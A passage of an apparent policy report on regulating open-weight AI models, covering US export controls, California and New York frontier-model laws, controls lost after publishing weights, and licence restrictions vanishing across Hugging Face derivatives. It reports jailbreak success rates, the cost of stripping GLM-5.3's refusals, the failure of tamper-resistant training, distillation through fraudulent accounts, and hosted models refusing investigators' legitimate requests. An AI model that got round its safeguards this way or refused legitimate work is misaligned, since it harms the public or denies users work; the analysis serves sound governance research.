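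The Commerce Department did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These cover "technology" as well as physical goods, and they treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

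How far the regulations reach depends on what crosses the border. The weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, but users of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained, for example, information needed to develop software for cyberattacks. Remote use of the model is the most doubtful case, since export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' access to American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the controls to such access.

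The government therefore stopped the activity for which its legal argument was weakest. The directive worked because Anthropic controlled all access to the models and could cut it off within hours, and because an American company cannot realistically ignore the Commerce Department, even when it doubts the legal argument.

### Why published weights fall outside export control

Open weights do cross borders, but the Export Administration Regulations do not apply to technology or software that is "published". Under section 734.7, technology or software is published when someone has made it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, for example by posting it on a website open to everyone. A model that anyone can download and pass on clearly meets this definition. A model whose licence forbade redistribution might not, but open-weight licences generally allow it.

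The exclusion is much older than open-weight AI and exists largely so that researchers can publish and teach without asking for a licence. Despite the exclusion, the regulations still apply to certain published encryption software and to some files that a 3D printer can turn directly into firearm parts. The Commerce Department has therefore decided at least once that a file can be too dangerous to exclude, and it could in principle write a similar exception for the weights of very capable models. Such a rule would probably face a challenge on free-speech grounds.

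In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced an export control, classified as 4E091, on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises this exemption for leaving most open AI development outside the export regime. The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, because restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better one. Each advance in open-weight models would therefore have narrowed the control on closed ones.

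That control no longer has any practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office, which is a few months too early. The announcement did not itself amend the regulations, which requires a separate notice in the Federal Register. Open-weight developers are unaffected either way, because the rule exempted them.

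If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model and the Commerce Department had sent the same letter three days after its release, Anthropic could have replied that published weights are not subject to the regulations. Even if it had complied in full, by closing its own service and deleting the files from its download page, foreign users would have kept running the copies they already had. The department's best opportunity would have been while the weights were still unpublished technology on an American company's servers. It is unclear whether an "is informed" letter could lawfully stop a company from publishing weights, since publication itself takes them outside the regulations.

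### California's and New York's laws

State law treats open and closed models much more evenly. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

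California requires every frontier developer to publish a report on a new frontier model when deploying it, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large frontier developers.

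SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available to others for modification or copying, which fits an open-weight release. A large company that publishes the weights of a model above the threshold therefore has the same duties before and at release as one that hosts such a model.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training computation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.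 The duties begin on 1 January 2027.

The computation threshold leaves out many open-weight models, including some from very large companies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5.1 billion of them to process any one token, a common design that makes a model cheaper to run. The usual estimate of training computation counts only the parameters in use. To reach the threshold, OpenAI would have had to train the model on about

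10^26 ÷ (6 × 5.1 × 10^9) ≈ 3.3 × 10^15 tokens,

or 3,300 trillion, which is far more text than any developer has reported using. OpenAI is a large frontier developer because of its hosted models, but gpt-oss-120b is almost certainly not a frontier model under either law, and OpenAI would owe no deployment report for it.

Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could remove these duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. Executive Order 14409 does not address pre-emption, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, so both laws remain in force unless Congress overrides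 them or a court strikes them down.

### Four developers under the three instruments

| | Voluntary federal review | Export control | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory with a hosted model | No duty, but strong pressure | Must comply with a directive | Duties above 10^26 operations |
| US company that publishes weights | Left out | No duty once the weights are public | Duties above 10^26 operations |
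| Chinese laboratory that publishes weights | Left out | No duty | Possible duties above 10^26 operations, hard to enforce |
| Individual who fine-tunes a downloaded model | Left out | No duty if the result is published | No duty |

The first two rows can describe the same company, because its legal position can depend more on how it plans to release a model than on what the model can do. When OpenAI prepares a leading hosted model, officials may ask to see it and to approve its first customers. When it prepares an open-weight model, the framework does not apply, and below 10^26 operations the state laws impose no requirements specific to that model.

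A Chinese laboratory may owe a duty under state law if it trains a model above the computation threshold and makes it available in California. Alibaba, for example, easily exceeds the revenue threshold. But a state attorney general would first have to establish how much computation the company had used, and would then struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no offices or assets in the United States. Export controls don't cover a Chinese model entering the United States, because they govern what leaves the country.

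Federal officials have considered other measures against Chinese models. According to Axios, these include an advisory against using the models, an order that would let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, and adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. A listing mainly restricts what Americans can send to a company, so it would not by itself prohibit them from using weights they had already downloaded. The hosting order would bind American companies, which the government can find, but not a person running the model at home.

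Individuals most clearly fall outside SB 53. Someone who fine-tunes a model trained with well over 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer, because the definition requires that person to have used that much computation on it. The 100-million-token fine-tune described earlier used less than a millionth of the threshold. The AI Act's test leaves some room to treat a person who removes safeguards as a provider, but SB 53 leaves no room to treat that person as a frontier developer.

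Such a person can still commit a crime. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409 instructs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, wire fraud and identity fraud. This is the only part of the order that applies equally to hosted and open-weight models, but it does not give anyone a duty to prevent these crimes.

### Which gaps are choices

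Most of the gaps in pre-release duties result from policy choices. The government could review open-weight models for 30 days, as it does closed ones, and California already applies the same requirements to both above its threshold. Legislators could lower that threshold or set one based on what a model can do. The Commerce Department could try to narrow the "published" exclusion, as it has for some firearm files. Each change would burden researchers and American open-weight developers, but none requires control over copies that have already left the developer.

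Policy can do much less after a model is released. The framework's promise not to restrict published models changes little in practice, because no agency could have recalled them. A broader export rule would have the same problem once a model was published. Officials could still regulate the American companies that host or buy a model, and Hoefer told Axios that the government was negotiating restrictions on Chinese models separately, as a matter of access and procurement.

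The other two gaps have mixed causes. The United States lacks practical power over Chinese laboratories because of where they are. It would have the same problem with Chinese carmakers, except that customs officers can stop a car at a port. Congress could at any time impose a duty on individual modifiers, such as a ban on publishing models whose safeguards they have deliberately removed, but enforcing it against people who use pseudonyms would be as hard as enforcing a lighter duty on modifiers in the EU.

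## What a developer can still control after publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly every means of supervising the model. It still controls its own hosted service, if it runs one, but its influence over downloaded copies is limited to what it trained into the weights before release. Before release, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, keep dangerous material out of the training data, or try to make the weights resist later changes. All three methods have had some success in tests, but people can undo or work around each of them, often cheaply.

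### The controls that end at publication

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face used in its investigation, on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that these controls included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. A researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, though Concordia isn't impartial because it has written a risk framework with Z.ai.

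Before the release, Z.ai could screen and monitor all use of the model, and it could have cancelled publication. Afterwards, it could screen and monitor only the customers of its own service. People who downloaded the weights also got the refusals trained into the model, but their requests did not pass through Z.ai's servers.

| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests and answers | The operator screens everything | Only if whoever runs the copy chooses to |
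| Logging and monitoring use | The operator | Only whoever runs the copy |
| Checking customers and suspending accounts | The operator | Nobody, unless a company offers the copy as a service |
| Correcting a fault | The operator changes the model for everyone | The developer can offer a new version, and each holder decides whether to switch |
| Withdrawing the model | The operator shuts it off | The developer can delete its download page, but existing copies still work |
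| Trained refusals | The developer can retrain them | They stay in the weights until someone removes them |

Anthropic automatically screens requests to its hosted models for signs of hacking or biological-weapons work, and can close the accounts of people who send such requests, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can rebuild most of these controls. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access control, logging, monitoring and policy enforcement among the jobs that such a company takes over. A bank will probably do this work because it has to answer to regulators and customers, but someone who downloaded the model to commit fraud will not.

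Some forms of release would let a developer keep part of its control. In split deployment, users run some of the model's layers and the developer keeps the rest on its servers, so nobody can use the model without the developer's cooperation. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and that researchers don't yet know how hard this would be for a large model. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Existing tools make this practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Neither method is an open-weight release in the usual sense, and Casper and colleagues discuss both as steps a developer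 might take before one.

### Why a corrected version does not replace the old one

A correction to GLM-5.3 would reach only the people who heard about it, downloaded the new file and decided to switch. Most modern software updates itself, as a web browser does by regularly checking its maker's servers for corrections and installing them. A file of weights contains only numbers, so it can't update itself, and the software that runs it often comes from someone other than the developer.

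Many users would have good reasons not to switch to a corrected version. A company that has tested its product with one version of a model may not want to test it again. Correcting the original also doesn't correct its derivatives. Someone who fine-tuned the faulty version to draft legal documents would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected one, and so would anyone who had built on that derivative. In a family like IBM's Granite 3.1, with its five generations of derivatives, a correction would need the cooperation of many developers who may never have been in contact with one another.

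A corrected release therefore works best for faults that users want fixed, such as the flattery in GPT-4o. It does much less against misuse, because someone planning a cyberattack will choose whichever version refuses least. The risk from an old version may fade as software makers repair the flaws it can find, but the developer has little influence over how quickly that happens.

The same permanence protects honest users, because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, for good reasons or bad, the way Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026. After that suspension, *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reported concerns about the reliability of American AI infrastructure.

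### Training a model to refuse

A language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, from a very large body of text. The developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests, either with examples of refusals or by rewarding it for refusing. This changes the weights so that refusal becomes the most likely response to a request that looks harmful, but it does not erase the knowledge the model would need to comply.

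The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tested how well such training worked in GLM-5.2. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it tested the model as a self-hosting user would find it, without the protections of Z.ai's service.

The testers gave GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The testers also gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. GLM-5.2 never refused, although each task could run to 300 messages. CAISI concluded that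 the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks when a request isn't openly malicious. The model also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models in the test, though less often than the other Chinese models.

In tests by the safety non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The choice of tasks probably explains much of why this result is starker than CAISI's, since a dual-use task can look like ordinary research. Strict refusals can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when hosted models refused its investigators' requests.

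CAISI tested the American models through their hosted services, with the developers' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only its training to make it refuse. The comparison realistically reflects what users of hosted and open-weight models get, but it does not show that American developers are better at training refusals.

CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because its testers varied only the prompts, not the weights. Anthropic researchers went further with GLM-5.3 and found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). None of the techniques succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

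The breakdown in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) shows that this contrast combines two effects. Anthropic tried each variant 50 times. A technique that anyone could use through an ordinary prompt worked on GLM-5.3 in 64% of attempts and failed on Claude. The other two worked in 92% and 100% of attempts, but they depend on a kind of access that Anthropic does not give its customers, so nobody could try them on Claude. Only the 64% figure reflects how the two companies' safeguards compare under the same attack. The higher figures measure what a user gains from having the weights.

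Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Its tests put GLM-5.3 close to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. CAISI's assessment in September placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models on cyber tasks. Vonk attributes the difference partly to scoring, since CAISI counts the best of three attempts and gives partial credit. But CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date, so Anthropic's commercial interest is not enough reason to dismiss the concern about GLM-5.3's safeguards.

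Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", although Z.ai spent two weeks strengthening the model's safeguards. Vonk points out that both accounts can be true, because any refusals Z.ai added then turned out to be removable.

### What removing the refusals costs

Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals. Vonk reports that this took about 2,200 hours of computing on specialised chips and cost roughly $4,400, and that Anthropic thinks an experienced team could do it in about 600 hours for $1,200. The modified model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions.

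A November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China puts the cost at "a few thousand dollars in compute". This is probably not an independent estimate, since the committees describe Anthropic's findings in the same passage. Both figures leave out the pay of the people who do the work and the cost of running the model afterwards. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which a criminal would have to rent or own.

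Anthropic's figures make it possible to check a real case against the AI Act's computation criterion. A chip that rents for about $2 an hour can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the whole job took at most about

2,200 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 8 × 10^21 FLOP.

Someone modifying a model above the EU's systemic-risk threshold would have to use at least 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to count as a provider under the compute criterion. That is about 400 times the compute used to remove nearly all the refusals from one of the most capable open-weight models. The fallback threshold for other general-purpose models, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is still about four times that compute, so removing the refusals would not meet either threshold.

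Most users never have to remove the safeguards themselves, because others publish modified versions. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, according to Vonk. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss. Hugging Face hosts thousands of such models, but even 10,000 would be only about half a percent of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues counted there. The number of models is a poor measure of how many people use them, though, and some of those users have legitimate reasons, such as analysing real attacks.

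### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still contains the knowledge they were meant to withhold. A developer can try to keep that knowledge out by using software, before pretraining, to find and delete training text relevant to, say, biological weapons. Anyone who wants the model's help with the subject then has to teach it the subject, which should take more work than removing a refusal.

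The best-known test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by O'Brien and colleagues. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the models on text related to biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects in the filtered models.

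The 2026 review by Casper and colleagues, which O'Brien co-wrote, describes the method's weaknesses. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training, but it removed many harmless documents. If a filter misses something important, the developer may find out only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave them a textbook or paper that contained the answer. The operator of a hosted model could watch for this kind of use, but nobody can do so on a private copy. A model that knows nothing about a subject might be worse at finding the right paper, as human novices are, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

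Other attempts have had mixed results. OpenAI's researchers found one version of filtering ineffective when they applied it to gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering protects more durably when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. Filtering does little about niche topics or general tendencies such as toxic language. Developers often don't disclose how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell why some attempts worked and others didn't.

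Filtering looks least promising for hacking, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. A developer that filtered its pretraining text carefully could also still add dangerous abilities in later training without intending to. On the *GLM-5.3* download page, Z.ai writes that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation tests, and its cyber abilities grew faster than Z.ai expected. Someone else with the published weights and enough money to continue the training could also add dangerous abilities.

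Resistance to 10,000 training steps may also be a weaker barrier than it sounds. Casper and colleagues note that an attack with thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker might have more trouble finding suitable text to train on, but researchers don't yet know how much this would slow an attack.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have also tried to protect models that already have dangerous knowledge. One approach is unlearning, which is further training meant to suppress what a model knows about a subject. Another is to repeatedly fine-tune the model during training as an attacker would, each time adjusting the weights so that the next attempt makes less progress.

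To test a defence, researchers fine-tune the protected model on harmful examples and count the steps until the unwanted behaviour returns. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that attackers have consistently undone even the leading methods within dozens of steps. The best result they know of in independent testing is several hundred steps. Part of this gap may come from the units, since a step usually covers several examples. At 32 examples a step, 300 steps would be almost 10,000 examples.

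The rest of the gap probably arises because researchers tend to train a model against a narrow class of attacks, and a defence that holds against one kind of tampering can fail against another. Someone may also merge the model with another or compress it, and researchers have hardly studied how well tamper-resistant training holds up when an attacker does this deliberately. Methods that do survive repeated fine-tuning usually reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably, which a developer competing for users will be reluctant to accept.

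Casper and colleagues think that anyone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically aim only to make removing them more laborious. Petropoulos and colleagues accept the criticisms of tamper-resistant methods but consider it far too early to dismiss the methods. Their position seems fair for a young field, but no developer can rely on these methods for a model it wants to publish now.

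A developer can instead assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and measure how dangerous the model is without them before deciding whether to publish. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025. It postponed the release, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that even then the model was no more dangerous than others already available. Outside reviewers could run the same test, so removable safeguards alone don't make a review pointless. As of early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

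Petropoulos and colleagues object to OpenAI's standard because, if every developer compares its model with those already published, each release raises the level of danger that the next developer can call acceptable. OpenAI also made the decision without external oversight.

### Jailbreaks and copying affect hosted models too

Hosted models are far from secure. Developers train refusals into them much as they do with open-weight models, and attackers find prompts that get past those refusals. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* mentions a study of terrorist groups that jailbreak commercial chatbots to plan attacks. Some operators also make little use of the control they have. TechInformed reports that when American and British government agencies tested Kimi K3, before Moonshot had published the weights, its safeguards did not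 stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

Hosted models and private copies differ in what anyone can do after an attack succeeds. The operator of a hosted model may find the jailbreak in its logs, block it, retrain the model and close the account. The attacker and everyone who copied the jailbreak then have to find another. This protection depends on the operator noticing the attack, and a careful attacker may go unnoticed. On a private copy, nobody is monitoring for jailbreaks, and the attacker can try as often as the hardware allows. If the attacker changes the weights, the change is permanent and anyone can share the result.

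Hosting a model also doesn't stop people from copying its abilities by distillation, which requires only the model's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models, even though the American companies controlled access to them.

A company that detects someone collecting its model's outputs to train another model can stop further collection, but it has no control over a model already trained on them. The new model has different weights and only some of the original's abilities, and its developer decides which safeguards to include. If that developer publishes the weights, neither developer can recall them.

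A hosted developer's control therefore delays the spread of dangerous abilities more than it prevents it. AISI regards the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed systems to prepare. Anthropic used that time to give selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone with the hardware could run GLM-5.3.

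## Whether licence terms and model cards follow a model through its copies

A developer that cannot control downloaded copies of its model can still use its licence to forbid certain uses and require anyone who passes the model on to pass on the conditions too. On Hugging Face, however, these restrictions often disappear at the first derivative model. Even where they remain, it is doubtful that a court would enforce them against someone who had no dealings with the developer.

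### Where developers write their conditions

A use-restricting licence lists prohibited uses of the model, such as surveillance or writing malware. Examples include Meta's Llama licences, Google's terms for its Gemma models and the OpenRAIL family of "responsible AI" licences. Gemma's terms prohibit sexual chatbots and require anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to give every recipient a copy of the agreement. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow any use and mainly require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice.

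A model card is the documentation published with a model. Researchers at Google proposed the format in 2019 to describe what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. On Hugging Face the card is also the model's web page, and a block of machine-readable data at the top can list the licence and the parent model. Users can learn about a restriction from the card, but the card doesn't oblige them to follow it.

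Many popular models have no use restrictions to pass on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy, and 61.4% had a permissive licence. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the models' cards and licences don't mention it. Most Qwen models are licensed under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights and sets out all the conditions for redistribution. Chae and colleagues argue that this leaves no legal room for a separate policy that restricts use.

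### Why abilities pass to a derivative and restrictions do not

A derivative model starts from the original's weights, so it keeps most of the original's abilities. The licence and model card are separate text, and the person who uploads the derivative creates a new page for it. The model works just as well if they leave the licence field empty or enter "apache-2.0" out of habit.

Laufer and colleagues found signs that people put little effort into model cards for derivatives. A parent's card is on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives have a card whose wording suggests that software generated it. In 15% of about 320,000 parent-derivative pairs, the two models had different licences, and the derivative's was usually less restrictive. Derivatives that dropped Gemma's terms most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT licences instead, neither of which contains Gemma's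 restrictions.

### The audit of Hugging Face

Hugging Face has too many models to check these pages by hand. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, counted 1.63 million in April 2025. By October the site had 2,142,823 public repositories, each normally holding one model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, audited them all by computer.

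They first worked out which models came from which. Their software searched the cards' metadata and text for parent models, and also used naming habits, such as the suffixes people add to quantized versions. This produced 1,033,781 links between a model and its direct derivative.

The software then looked for each model's licence. If a repository named a known licence but didn't include its text, the researchers used the standard text. A rule-based classifier gave each licence points for referring to an acceptable use policy, using words such as "malware" or "surveillance" near a prohibition, and mentioning known restrictive licences in a policy context. A licence with at least one point counted as restricting use.

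Xu and colleagues found 1,916 restricted models with no parent of their own, which they treated as sources. These had 133,812 descendants within ten derivation steps. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps. If h is the number of steps from the source, the fitted curve is

R(h) = 2^(−h/1.31).

About 59% of restrictions survive one step (R(1) = 2^(−0.76)), about 20% survive three, and about 7% survive five. Each step removes roughly four in ten of the remaining restrictions. The curve fits the data closely (R² = 0.98).

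This loss is much greater than the 15% of licence changes that Laufer and colleagues found, probably because the studies counted different things. Laufer and colleagues included the many models that started with permissive licences and so had no restriction to lose. Xu and colleagues followed only restricted models and counted a missing licence as a loss.

### How many derivatives outsiders can audit

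Even when a derivative has lost its restriction, an outsider can sometimes tell from the public record. For example, a model's MIT licence visibly conflicts with its parent's OpenRAIL licence if the parent's licence must pass to derivatives. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured the share of descendants whose status an outsider could determine from public evidence. A model fails this test if it has no recognisable licence information, if one of its ancestors has none, or if it merges models with conflicting terms and doesn't explain how they apply.

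| Steps from the source | Still shows a restriction (fitted curve) | Outsiders can audit it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 38% |
| 2 to 4 | 35%, falling to 12% | Above 50% at some steps |
| 6 | 4% | 26% |
| 7 | 2% | 9% |

The auditable share drops sharply, recovers and then drops again. Xu and colleagues don't explain the recovery. It may occur because many first-step derivatives are quantized copies that nobody builds on, while the models that do have descendants may be better documented.

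After one step, the number of models that show a restriction is higher than the number outsiders can audit. This can happen because a model may show a restrictive licence while another of its ancestors has no licence. The counts also differ because a model descended from several restricted sources counts several times in the first measure but only once in the second.

Xu and colleagues define a "governance horizon" as the first step at which outsiders can audit no more than 20% of models, and they place it at seven steps. The 20% cut-off is a convention. They consider the result stable because the horizon is still seven steps with a 10% cut-off and six with 30%. With a 40% cut-off, however, it falls to one step.

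For most users, the loss at the first step, where outsiders cannot determine the status of 62% of derivatives, matters more than the horizon. Most derivatives are only a few steps from their source, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that just 7% of downloads go to models with two or more rounds of derivation behind them.

### How far the audit can be trusted

The classifier seems accurate enough for this purpose. It found 81 of the 89 restrictive licences in a set of 200 licence texts that a person and a language model had labelled, and wrongly flagged three of the other 111. But the set consisted of the most common licences on the platform, so the classifier may do worse on unusual ones.

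Some of the audit's choices probably make the results look better than they should. It counted a derivative as keeping its restriction if the page named a restrictive licence, even without the licence text. It also included only derivatives that something public connects to a parent, so it would miss a model if someone removed its safeguards and hid where it came from. On the other hand, Xu and colleagues left out repositories with restricted access, which may include some where users have to accept the terms before downloading.

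The audit measures what people disclose, which doesn't show whether they follow the licence. Someone can copy a licence faithfully and still use the model for fraud, while a hobbyist who forgot to fill in the licence field may do nothing the licence forbids. A legal obligation may also continue after every public record of it has gone. The data come from a single month, so they can't show whether disclosure is improving.

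### The comparison with Python packages

Xu and colleagues studied the Python Package Index, a public library of software components, to see whether all open software loses its licence terms in this way. Programmers build on a package by listing it in a machine-readable file, and the original package normally keeps its own licence.

The researchers started from packages under the GPL, which requires software built on the code to keep the same terms. They scored each licence from 0 for permissive to 1 for the GPL and similar licences. The average fell from 1 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to how people derive models, since a derivative contains altered weights but no automatic reference to its parent's terms.

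That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is fairly weak support for it. The researchers measured how strict the packages' licences were, not whether anyone could audit them. At the first step, where most derivatives are, packages did no better than models. The later levelling-off could also happen if a steady share of programmers prefer strict licences, whatever they build on.

### Why mandatory declaration worked better in simulations

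Hugging Face could fill in some of the missing licence information itself. Xu and colleagues simulated three rules for models without recognisable licence information. Under the first, such a model inherits the strictest licence intent among its ancestors. Under the second, it inherits their intent only if they agree. The third requires every model to have a declared status, and treats a model as restricted if it has nothing to inherit. The table gives the average horizon, in steps, when each rule covers only some of the undocumented models.

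| Share of models reached | Inherit the strictest | Inherit if ancestors agree | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 | Over 30 |

A model cannot inherit a licence if none of its ancestors stated one, and a single undocumented model also leaves the status of its descendants in doubt. Mandatory declaration fills these gaps. The 75% figures are uncertain because the result depends heavily on which models the rule misses. In individual runs with mandatory declaration, the horizon ranged from eight steps to more than 30.

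Part of the advantage follows from how the simulation works. It counts a default label of "restricted" as an answer even if the original developer never restricted anything, and it leaves out uploaders who make false declarations. An uploader who wants to get rid of a restriction could choose "MIT" from the menu. Xu and colleagues therefore also want technical records that stay with the model, such as signed licence histories or information embedded in the weights, but they describe these methods as immature.

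### Even permissive licences lose their terms

People might drop use restrictions because they dislike them, but the conditions of a permissive licence take almost no effort to meet, so checking them tests whether any terms survive copying. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub. It then checked whether the datasets, models and applications labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause included the licence text and copyright notice that these licences require people to preserve.

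Of 4,077 such models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a notice. Large organisations did no better, as only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers had both. By contrast, 74.2% of the applications on GitHub had both. The researchers think the platforms' design explains much of this difference, because GitHub users customarily add a licence file, while Hugging Face users select a label for the model's page.

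Even when a model was fully documented, the applications that used it rarely included its copyright notice. The researchers checked 2,104 links between such models and applications, and found the notice in the application in only 121 cases (5.75%). Not every missing notice is a breach, because the licences require the notice when someone redistributes the model, and an application that fetches the model from Hugging Face each time it runs may not be redistributing anything.

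The earlier study by Jewitt and colleagues also covered restrictive licences. It counted 35.5% of links from a model to an application as breaking the model's terms, mostly because a model with a use-restricting licence was used in an application with a permissive one. The figure depends heavily on which licences count as incompatible. Under two older sets of rules, written without AI licences in mind, the rates were 1.1% and 3.2%.

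When a model is hosted on a company's servers, its users may not see the licence even if nobody has deleted it. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without disclosing that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Beyond the source code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) reports that Cursor used Kimi through another company's servers, and that its million daily users never received a file that could have contained the licence. An outside developer discovered the connection within hours. Cursor's co-founder called the omission a mistake, and Moonshot said the arrangement was an authorised partnership. The licence required large commercial users to credit Kimi, but whether Cursor had met that condition was never publicly settled.

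### The case for better model cards

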